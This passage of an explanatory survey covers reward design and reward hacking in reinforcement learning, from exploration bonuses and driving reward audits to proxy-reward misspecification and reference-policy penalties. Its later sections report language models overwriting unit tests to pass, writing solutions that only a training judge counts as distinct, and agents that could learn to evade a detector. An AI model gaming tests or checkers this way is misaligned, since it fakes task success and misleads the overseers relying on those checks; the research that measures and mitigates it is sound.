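Across 61 Atari games, an agent with ordinary RND had a 49% chance of outscoring one with no bonus, while EIPO with RND had a 65% chance. EIPO with RND also had a 59% chance of outscoring a version whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, much as it would with a fading bonus. In Carnival, α fell late in training, just as the score jumped. A fixed schedule would have removed the bonus by then.

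EIPO's protection is limited by the quality of its comparison policy. If both policies miss the same distant reward, the agent meets the condition without finding it. The gains were also less consistent when EIPO was used with a different curiosity bonus. But the method is useful for handling resource costs because, if the designer includes the resource charge in the task reward, exploration whose charge exceeds the reward it earns will push α up.

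### New wording for the same solution

Language models produce less varied solutions when developers train them on problems with automatically checked answers. A correct solution earns the same reward whether it is new or repeated, so one that is slightly more common early on gets reinforced more often and becomes more common still. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) measured this using problems for which a program can check both whether an answer is right and which solution it is. In 14 of 15 comparisons, a 3-billion-parameter model's correct solutions were less varied after training. The model initially solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, but after one form of training it did so for as few as 22.

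*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists more than a dozen attempts to encourage exploration in such training. Many use an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over many possible next tokens. The bonus's effects are hard to control. In *Magistral* (2025), a report by the company Mistral, the same bonus weight was used in two settings, and entropy fell during training on mathematics alone but grew excessively during training on mathematics and code. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that an entropy bonus helped on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with many valid solutions, but hurt on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

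Novelty bonuses carry a more obvious risk. As Yang and colleagues point out, a model can look novel by writing nonsense. *CDE* (2025) therefore caps its bonus for surprising text at a fraction of the task reward. *Count Counts* (2025), which adapts visit counts to language models, ignores program code in answers to mathematics problems that involve no tools. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives its bonus only to correct answers. These precautions should limit nonsense, but a model can still earn the bonus by writing a correct solution in unusual words.

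Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested whether diversity bonuses produce different methods or just different wording. They trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, then used another language model, GPT-5.2, to group correct solutions by approach. Its groupings matched human labels on 85% of 80 pairs, about as well as the human annotators' labels matched each other. The table gives accuracy on a set of olympiad problems and the average number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions to other problems.

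| Training | Accuracy, 3 billion parameters | Approaches | Accuracy, 7 billion parameters | Approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 2.30 | 19.1% | 1.96 |
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 27.8% | 1.79 | 37.1% | 1.76 |
| Bonus for distance in meaning | 26.5% | 1.85 | 31.9% | 1.51 |
| Bonus for different wording | 28.2% | 1.52 | 38.4% | 1.52 |
| Bonus for different equations | 29.3% | 1.88 | 39.4% | 1.57 |

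The larger model used fewer approaches after training with any of the three bonuses than after training on correctness alone. The smaller model used slightly more with two of them, but still far fewer than before training. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) introduced the wording and equation bonuses as part of a method called DIVER. They kept the wording and equations varied, as designed, but 80.6% of the late gain in textual variety came from solutions that used the same approach, so the models were largely rewriting the same solutions. Although these two bonuses failed to preserve different approaches, models trained with them were slightly more accurate than those trained with GRPO.

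Lee and colleagues then tried to reward different approaches directly. A second judge, a Qwen model, grouped the correct answers by approach during training, and each answer in a group of n earned 1/√n. This is the count bonus again, applied to the judge's groups instead of places. By that judge's grouping, the average number of approaches ended up 18% below the untrained model's. By the grouping of GPT-5.2, which played no part in the training, it fell 38%, from 2.30 to 1.43, which is lower than with no diversity bonus. Two variants of the formula did little better. The model had learned to write solutions that only the training judge classified as different. The experiment used a single small model, so it doesn't settle whether larger models would do the same.

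A stricter check on what counts as different may help. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) trains models to solve optimisation problems and gives a larger bonus to successful answers that use rarer strategies. Fixed rules compare the model's strategy label with the program it wrote, so it can't earn the bonus by relabelling the same method.

d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid a bonus altogether. Their method stores one verified example of each distinct solution that the model finds, and keeps training on the stored examples with equal weight. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, it raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 90% relative to a standard method, and nearly doubled the effective number of distinct solutions. Rival diversity methods did well on some kinds of problem but not consistently. The method can preserve only solutions that the model has already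 found, and it needs a program that can tell them apart. It also treats every solution as equally valuable, even if one uses far more resources than another.

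## Checking driving rewards by arithmetic before training

A designer can find some faults in a reward function before training an agent on it by working out which behaviour would score best. The standard teaching example is a small grid world from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Hahsler's *MDP* reproduces the grid world's rules.

The agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a grid three squares high and four wide. The top-right square is an exit worth +1, the square below it is an exit worth −1, and a wall fills the second square of the middle row. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Every step that doesn't reach an exit gives a reward of −0.04.

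That 0.04 is a penalty for using a resource, and changing it changes the best policy. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) gives the ranges below. Other policies are best in the gaps between them.

| Cost per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0 (each step earns reward) | Avoid both exits and never leave |
| 0 to 0.0221 | Take no risk: next to the −1 exit, walk into a wall until a slip leads away from it |
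| 0.04 | Take the long way round, but accept a small risk next to the −1 exit |
| 0.0850 to 0.4278 | Take the shortest route to +1, even past the −1 exit |
| Above 1.6284 | From the start, head for the −1 exit, because it is nearer |

From the third square of the bottom row, for example, the agent can reach the good exit in three moves, but it has to pass the bad exit and has roughly a one in ten chance of slipping into it. Going back round the wall takes seven moves. The agent takes the longer route when the penalty per move is 0.04 and the shorter one when it is above 0.085.

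The last threshold is easy to check roughly. The bad exit is four moves from the start and the good one is five. If moves never slipped, taking the bad exit would save one step and lose 2 points, so it would be worthwhile only if the penalty per step were above 2. Because moves do slip, each square takes about 1.25 attempts, which lowers the threshold to about 2/1.25 = 1.6.

Nobody can solve for the best policy of a car in traffic this way, but a designer can still add up the reward for a few simple trips and check whether the totals rank the trips sensibly.

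### Eight checks on published reward functions

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for published research on self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They collected all 13 papers they could find on reinforcement learning for driving from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and added 6 from respected driving-research venues. They arbitrarily chose 10 of the 19 as "focus papers" and wrote to the researchers for missing details.

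Their eight checks are below. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewarding a way of driving instead of results, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 |
| Preference order | A clearly worse trip earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 |
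| Risk tolerance | Driving earns more than staying parked even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents show a bad habit that the reward encourages | 1 mild case |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that matters | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers tuned the reward until their agent did well | 8 of 8 |
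| Incomplete description | The publication omits part of the reward function, the discount factor, the step length or the rules for ending an episode | 9 of 10 |

The totals differ because collisions appear impossible in one focus paper's task, and only eight papers describe how their rewards were designed.

Shaping took more forms than any other fault. One reward function deducts 0.01 for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Another adds 0.5 for every vehicle overtaken. None of the eight focus papers that used shaping separated it from the goal or mentioned a guarantee such as the 1999 shaping theorem.

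For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions reward the crash more. One of the seven was published with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the other papers also used. That function gives 1 point per metre of progress, so a crash halfway along a 1-kilometre route earns about 501 points, and staying parked earns 0. According to Knox and colleagues, it deducts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car, which equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

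The paper reports only one loophole, in which a racing car stayed in the middle of the track, as its reward encouraged, when a better line was available. It suggests that designers had probably already found and removed the more blatant loopholes by trial and error.

### How many crashes a reward function accepts

Two reward functions passed the second check, so the next question is how much risk of crashing they accept. Suppose a trip ends in a crash with probability p and otherwise succeeds, and let U be the total reward for each outcome. Driving and staying parked earn the same on average when

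p·U(crash) + (1 − p)·U(success) = U(not driving)

Solving for p gives the indifference point:

p = [U(success) − U(not driving)] / [U(success) − U(crash)]

If the chance of a crash is below p, driving earns more than staying parked.

One of the two functions comes from a 2018 paper by Isele, Rahimi and colleagues on cars crossing intersections. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that a car which never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds. The totals are then:

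- success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- not driving: −100 × 0.01 = −1
- crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1

The indifference point is therefore a crash probability of 1.8/10.9 = 0.165, so a policy that crashes on 16 of every 100 attempts still earns more than one that stays parked. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so this is equivalent to one collision per 0.11 km of driving.

Knox and colleagues compare the reward functions with a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. They start from police-reported crashes for that age group, the most crash-prone in the data, and multiply the risk by 37 to account for alcohol. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions accepts about one collision per kilometre, 2,000 times the drunk teenager's rate. The teenager would therefore have roughly one collision every 2,000 km, and the intersection reward function accepts about 18,000 times that rate.

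The time charge accounts for a good part of the intersection result. Without it, the three outcomes would earn 1, 0 and −10, and the indifference point would be 1/11, or 9%. The charge falls most heavily on the parked car, which loses 0.01 per step for the full 20 seconds. Isele and colleagues also used scenarios with a 60-second limit. There a parked car would lose 3 points, and the indifference point would rise to 35% if crossing still took 4 seconds. A designer could thus double the accepted crash rate just by extending the time limit. (These sums ignore discounting. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 applied at every step, the original 16.5% would be about 13%.)

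To match even the drunk teenager on this crossing, the reward would need an indifference point of about 1 in 100,000, which would require a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

Such a penalty could easily prevent learning, because an agent that still crashes often would score best by staying parked, much as the mountain car learned to stand still. Knox and colleagues discuss this objection, but they think the goal shouldn't depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest, but did not test, starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well or raising the collision penalty during training until it reaches its true value.

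The comparison is too strict for some of these projects. One reward function was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't be judged by real-world safety standards. They also had to guess some speeds and route lengths, though the guesses would have to be very wrong to close a 2,000-fold gap.

They suggest expressing every term in money, so that designers don't have to invent weights. Fuel already has a price. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a designer can price a small change in the risk of death. Other terms are harder to price, even progress. A reward proportional to distance gives the same score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

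### Tuning by trial and error

Designers usually set the weights by training an agent, watching it, adjusting the reward function and trying again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function this way. The study then tested the practice on Hungry-Thirsty, a task with a known true objective.

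The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can't eat while thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

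Booth and colleagues first trained a simple learning algorithm on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked them by how well the agents did on the true objective. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the ranking changed almost completely. The correlation between rankings was 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order. In one case, agents went without hunger for a total of roughly 5,000 to 20,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, and 87,000 to 102,000 with a factor of 0.8. So a reward function that looks good after trial and error may only suit the settings its designer used.

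In the study, 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly graduate students, also had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Sixteen of them (53%) submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. Most of these functions failed only when the food and water were far apart, and 25 of the 30 worked when the two were in adjacent corners.

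Booth and colleagues measured overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had passed over a function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a fairly loose test, because that function may have done worse with the algorithm the participant was using. However, choosing a reward function by its results with one algorithm is also how it becomes tied to that algorithm.

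One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. Rough arithmetic shows why this can happen when the food is nine steps from the water:

- **Going to eat:** On a good trip, the agent earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps to the food, then about 9 in total from eating before it gets thirsty. It loses 0.35 on the step when thirst sets in and 1 on each of the nine steps back. That comes to 2.35 over 28 steps, or 0.08 per step.
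- **Staying at the water:** Even if the agent is thirsty a tenth of the time, it earns 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step.

If the food were three steps away, a good trip would earn about 0.4 per step, and going to eat would be worthwhile.

Most participants never did a sum like this. While they worked, 83% talked about how good each state was in itself, and only 30% mentioned how rewards build up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the wrong reward functions. Nearly all participants (97%) also added shaping, although every available algorithm could have learned from the true objective alone. The study covers a single toy problem, so the percentages may not carry over to larger tasks. More training runs might expose such errors there, or there might be more ways to make them.

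### Scoring a reward function against human rankings

Few real tasks have a known true objective to check against, but people can often say which of two attempts is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned such judgements into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A trajectory is a record of what the agent did and what happened. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the designer calculates which one in each pair earns more under the reward function. Without ties, the coefficient is

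(pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Its full formula, Kendall's tau-b, adjusts for ties. Calculating the coefficient doesn't require training an agent on the reward function.

Suppose a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on the rest averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is more than the parked car earns, but most people would prefer the parked car. The other five pairwise comparisons among the four options (a successful drive, staying parked, a crash and the 90% car) agree with human judgement. The coefficient is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of comparisons, so here it is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

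The coefficient weights every pair equally, so a value of 0.67 doesn't show that the one disagreement is over a car that crashes on every tenth trip. The indifference point, 10/60 or 17%, is more informative here.

In the first user study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, guided by a ranking of 12 trajectories. Their choice was the reward function that trained better agents in 65% of cases without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% with both the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. They also rated the work as less demanding. The ranking came from the task's true objective instead of a person, so it was less noisy than most human rankings would be.

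Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, set a harder test in which another 11 practitioners had to choose all eight weights in the reward function for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. For each pair of attempts, everyone could see whether their weights favoured the one an expert preferred, but only six also saw the coefficient.

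Agents trained on those six reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test), but the groups are small. The 20% figure has a standard error of 20 percentage points, as it would if one participant's agents always succeeded and the other four's always failed.

The coefficient didn't save much labour either. Participants who saw it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed a method for learning a reward function directly from the human comparisons, using a smooth version of the coefficient. In three standard tasks, this method did at least as well as the usual one for learning from preferences.

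### Behaviour that nobody has listed

These checks cover only behaviour that someone has thought to include. If OpenAI had compared finishing the boat race with crashing and with staying at the start, it would still have missed circling in the lagoon. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking varied trajectories, for example from agents partly trained on different reward functions. That should cover more behaviour, but it will still leave out any exploit that none of those agents finds.

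The same problem arises in new surroundings. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues point out in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that designers make sure a reward function works in the situations they have in mind, but agents later encounter other situations. Their method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. The agent then plans cautiously where that evidence leaves room for doubt.

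*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) instead looks for situations that reveal faults in the reward while the designer can still correct them. In tests with a simulated designer, this produced better reward functions than choosing situations at random or choosing those that looked hardest. In one situation, the reward led the car to crash on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, a fault that a designer who tested only heavy traffic would have missed.

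Language models can now design reward functions by trial and error, revising them after each round of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several such systems. In tasks where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, but two of the paper's authors watched videos of the behaviour and judged all 9 unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well.

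Blind spots in human judgement also limit the trajectory alignment coefficient. The raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated well with the benchmark score for simple arm movements (0.78), but only weakly for tasks such as helping a patient (0.36). *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that some of what matters is hard to see on video. One policy for scratching a simulated patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A person ranking videos could easily miss that, and a reward function with no term for force might not penalise it.

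## Wrong weights in traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators

A designer can't test a reward function for an exploit that nobody has imagined, but a capable enough agent may find the exploit in training. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of varying ability on the same flawed reward functions and measured how well each did on the true objective.

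They used four simulators. In the traffic simulator, the agent controls a few of the many cars, and the rest follow a standard model of human driving. In the COVID-19 simulator, it tightens or loosens social-distancing rules each day for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose simulator, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the fourth, the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river.

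### Nine flawed reward functions

Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty proxies for these simulators and sorted the faults into three kinds:

- **Misweighting:** The proxy has the right terms but the wrong rates of exchange. If the true objective counts both commuting time and acceleration (which adds to carbon emissions), a proxy that charges too little for acceleration is misweighted.
- **Ontological error:** A different concept stands in for the right one, such as average speed for commuting time.
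- **Scope error:** The proxy covers too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

The last two columns show whether the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and whether their behaviour changed suddenly.

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Charges too little for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
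| Traffic | Charges too little for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Charges too little for harm to health | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Charges too little for jerky movement | Misweighting | No | No |
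| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Rewards low health risk instead of low cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Only one of the four misweighted rewards did harm here, compared with three of the four ontological errors. This fits the invented repair example, where a wrong price changes nothing until it crosses a threshold. But Pan and colleagues picked the nine faults by hand, so these proportions are weak evidence of how often each kind does harm in practice.

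### The car that wouldn't merge

In the clearest traffic case, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The true objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their car on the ramp and never merged.

An invented example shows why stopping earns more. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 drive at 27 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 can drive at 30, and the average speed is 600/21 = 28.6. At these speeds, stopping raises the proxy reward whenever there are more than nine highway cars for each stopped one.

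Over a one-kilometre commute, every driver needs 37 seconds with merging. With the ramp blocked, 20 drivers need 33 seconds, but the last one is still waiting when the simulation ends, say after five minutes. The average commute time is then at least 46 seconds, and each further minute of simulation adds about 3 seconds.

The waiting driver's time is a resource, but the proxy caps the penalty for using it. A stopped car counts as one zero in the average, however long it has been stopped.

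### How the agents' abilities mattered

Pan and colleagues mainly varied network size, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulator. The true reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases. In four of those it dropped sharply at a particular size, while the proxy reward jumped. They call these drops phase transitions. At the transition the agent adopts a different strategy, as the ramp car did, so extrapolating from the scores of smaller agents gives little warning of the drop.

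In the COVID-19 case, the larger network imposed restrictions much earlier than the smaller one, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because imposing restrictions before the public can see signs of an outbreak has a political cost, which the proxy left out.

Pan and colleagues also varied three other abilities, each in one simulator:

- **Training time:** In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undercharged for jerky movement at first raised the true reward and later lowered it. The table lists this fault as harmless, so a fault that does no harm as networks grow can still do harm as training continues.
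- **Precision of actions:** In traffic, they rounded the agent's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward.
- **Quality of observations:** In the COVID-19 simulator, testing more of the population gave the agent better information. The proxy reward showed no clear change, and the true reward fell slightly.

The glucose case is the most debatable. Pan and colleagues took the true objective to be the lowest expected cost, as it would be for a patient with little money. The proxy rewarded low health risk and ignored cost. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units or so. It didn't, so the larger networks' treatment was more expensive.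 But plenty of patients would pay the difference, and for them the larger networks did better.

### Spotting a bad policy by comparing it with a trusted one

The true reward may be hard to observe in real traffic or a real epidemic, so Pan and colleagues proposed a test for detectors. A detector gets one trusted policy, which people have judged acceptable, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic.

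Their detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities with those the trusted policy would have in the same situation. They take either the average or the range of these differences over the run. The table gives the chance that a detector scores a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, where 50% is guessing. Both columns measure the differences with the Hellinger distance.

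| Task | Problematic policies | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, misweighted | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, wrong scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed for commute time | 7 of 23 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Neither method works on every task, and the better one varies, so someone facing a new task wouldn't know which to use. Perhaps the average misses policies that differ from the trusted one only at a few decisive moments, such as the start of a lockdown. The samples are also tiny. With 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, there are only 21 pairs to rank, and 81.0% means the detector ranked 17 of them correctly.

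Detection would be harder if the agent were trained against the detector. Pan and colleagues note that the agent would then also be optimizing against the detector, so the detector would have to withstand deliberate evasion.

### Do more capable language models cheat more?

These agents were small networks, each trained for a single simulator. The trusted driver for the speed proxy had one hidden layer of four units. The sizes at which larger versions of it changed strategy cannot be applied to a language model.

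However, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a parallel in language models, a size threshold for reward hacking in one coding environment. Models visibly hacked the reward only if they also showed, when questioned directly, a measurable understanding of how the flawed checker scored their work.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied two models that learned to solve programming problems in a setting where they could overwrite the tests. For about 10 training steps, they often tried to overwrite them and failed. They then solved problems honestly until about step 25, when they returned to cheating and succeeded. This happened in all five runs of each model. Someone who inspected either model at step 20 could easily have concluded that the problem had gone away.

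But *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long tasks, found the opposite trend as models became more capable. Nearly all models passed the visible tests, and stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller, though it never reached zero.

I don't think these results conflict as much as they seem to.

Pan and colleagues held the reward function fixed and trained each network on it, while *SpecBench* compares finished models that had different training. A stronger model can more often do the work honestly, so it has less to gain from cheating. More training on a flawed reward tends to make cheating more likely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares the language model DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a sibling that had further reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, gives their exploit rates as 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3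 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, but declines to infer any general effect of scale from such comparisons.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports the same basic split between the two rewards. Agents trained in simple grid worlds reliably raised the reward they could observe, but their hidden safety score did not improve and sometimes got worse.

### Staying near a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues found that most of the faulty proxies correlated strongly with the true reward, both early in training and at the point of highest proxy reward, so the proxies weren't obviously bad. The only one they tested that correlated negatively was average speed at the merge.

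*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. The definition starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if its correlation r with the true reward is above 0 across the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

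With human drivers, higher speeds do go with shorter commutes. But human drivers hardly ever park on a ramp, so the correlation gives no information about what happens if they do. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize the agent for spending its time in situations that are rare under the reference policy. The agent maximizes

proxy return − λ√χ²

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Chi-squared, χ², compares the share of time p that the agent spends on each combination of situation and action with the reference policy's share q. It is the sum of (p − q)²/q over all combinations.

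Suppose human drivers spend 0.1% of their time stopped on the ramp and the agent spends 50%. If we count only two states, "stopped" and "not stopped", χ² is about 249 and its square root is 15.8. If human drivers stopped a tenth as often, the square root would rise to 50. The KL divergence, the usual penalty in language-model training, would rise only from 2.8 to 3.9. Chi-squared is thus much harsher than KL on behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows.

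The penalty comes with a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

provided the agent never does anything that the reference policy never does. To see why, subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward, and its variance is 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing how the agent spends its time can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that has to come from the true reward.

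With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.5 and √χ² = 0.6, the true gain is at least (0.5 − 0.36)/0.8 = 0.175 standard deviations. If r is 0.4 instead, the numerator is −0.05, so the bound no longer guarantees that the true reward improves. For the parked car, even at r = 0.8, the proxy gain would have to exceed 9.5 standard deviations to guarantee an improvement.

Penalizing unusual action probabilities isn't enough, because small differences in actions can add up. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks much like the reference policy, but it leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can give a comparable guarantee.

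Nobody can calculate the shares of time exactly in a large simulator, so the ORPO method trains a second network to distinguish the agent's situations from the reference policy's and estimates the penalty from that network's output.

### Results in the same simulators

Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the true and proxy rewards for glucose, so the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy puts the cost of insulin first. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Values closer to zero are better.

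| Policy | Traffic | COVID-19 | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The chi-squared penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulators, but only 11% in the COVID-19 simulator, where a KL penalty on situations alone did slightly better, scoring −10.24. Penalizing situations worked much better than penalizing action probabilities for glucose, and modestly better for traffic.

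These results are for the best penalty size, which Laidlaw and colleagues picked using the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that a designer who can't observe the true reward couldn't pick it this way. The penalty size matters. In traffic, a quarter of the best penalty gave −54.4, nearly as bad as no penalty. In glucose, five times the best penalty gave −113, worse than the reference policy.

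Liu and colleagues instead train the agent for the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. In the example with r = 0.8, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.175 to 0.20. Their agents had better worst-case results than ORPO's and remained competitive on the actual true reward. They found that ORPO's agents visited some situations that the reference policy rarely reaches, because the second network had too little training to flag them. Their method still needs an assumed correlation, but they choose it by worst-case performance, without looking at the true reward.

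### When the reference policy is weak

The guarantee is only relative to the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a near-optimal reference leads to a near-optimal result, but they also construct cases where the guaranteed gain can't exceed zero even though some policy beats the reference on both rewards. The references they used were fairly good, and the glucose reference imitated a controller that the simulator's original designers had tuned.

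*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether any penalty size would rank a good policy above both a safe but limited reference policy and a hacking policy. In the grid world Rocks and Diamonds, no size did so in any of 10 runs, with any of the three versions of the penalty. In another grid world, Absent Supervisor, a suitable size existed in every run for two of the versions and in 40% of runs for the third. Where no size works, any penalty strong enough to prevent the hack also blocks the improvement.

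Language models have a related problem. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that, for a given task, the best policy under a KL penalty has the same share of hacks among its fully rewarded answers as the reference model. Suppose the reference model passes the checker 10% of the time and a fifth of those passes are hacks. If training raises the pass rate to 90%, hacks rise from 2% to 18% of all answers. A chi-squared penalty on single answers has the same limitation because it also scales the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor.

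The penalty can still keep a model from producing nonsense. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chatbot on a learned reward, its answers beat the reference model's in 52.8% of comparisons with a chi-squared penalty and 51.5% with a KL penalty (medians of five runs), but one KL run fell to 12%. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that periodically resetting the reference model gave a significantly higher true reward than a single stage of training, although in theory the resets only amount to a weaker penalty.

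Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, compare the agent with the reference policy instead of anchoring the agent to it. Their method trains an agent on the proxy reward, then collects feedback on whether the agent's attempt or the reference policy's is better. It uses this feedback to learn a correction to add to the proxy, and repeats the process. When the proxy has ranked a pair wrongly, the method favors lowering the reward of the worse attempt over raising that of the better one, since most exploits come from rewards that are too high.

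In the traffic, COVID-19, glucose and grid-world environments, agents trained on the repaired rewards beat the reference policy. After the first round of comparisons, no rival method did better. The rivals included the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues, for which these reference policies were too weak. The repair method matched or beat its rivals even when the reference policy was randomly initialized.

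The comparisons came from the simulators' true rewards, with some random error, rather than from people. A person comparing two glucose attempts would have to judge two records of 5,760 steps each, or 20 days at five minutes per step. The repair also didn't always last. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained on the repaired glucose reward for longer than they had during the repair, the patient's results eventually got worse again.

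## Charging language models for each token of reasoning

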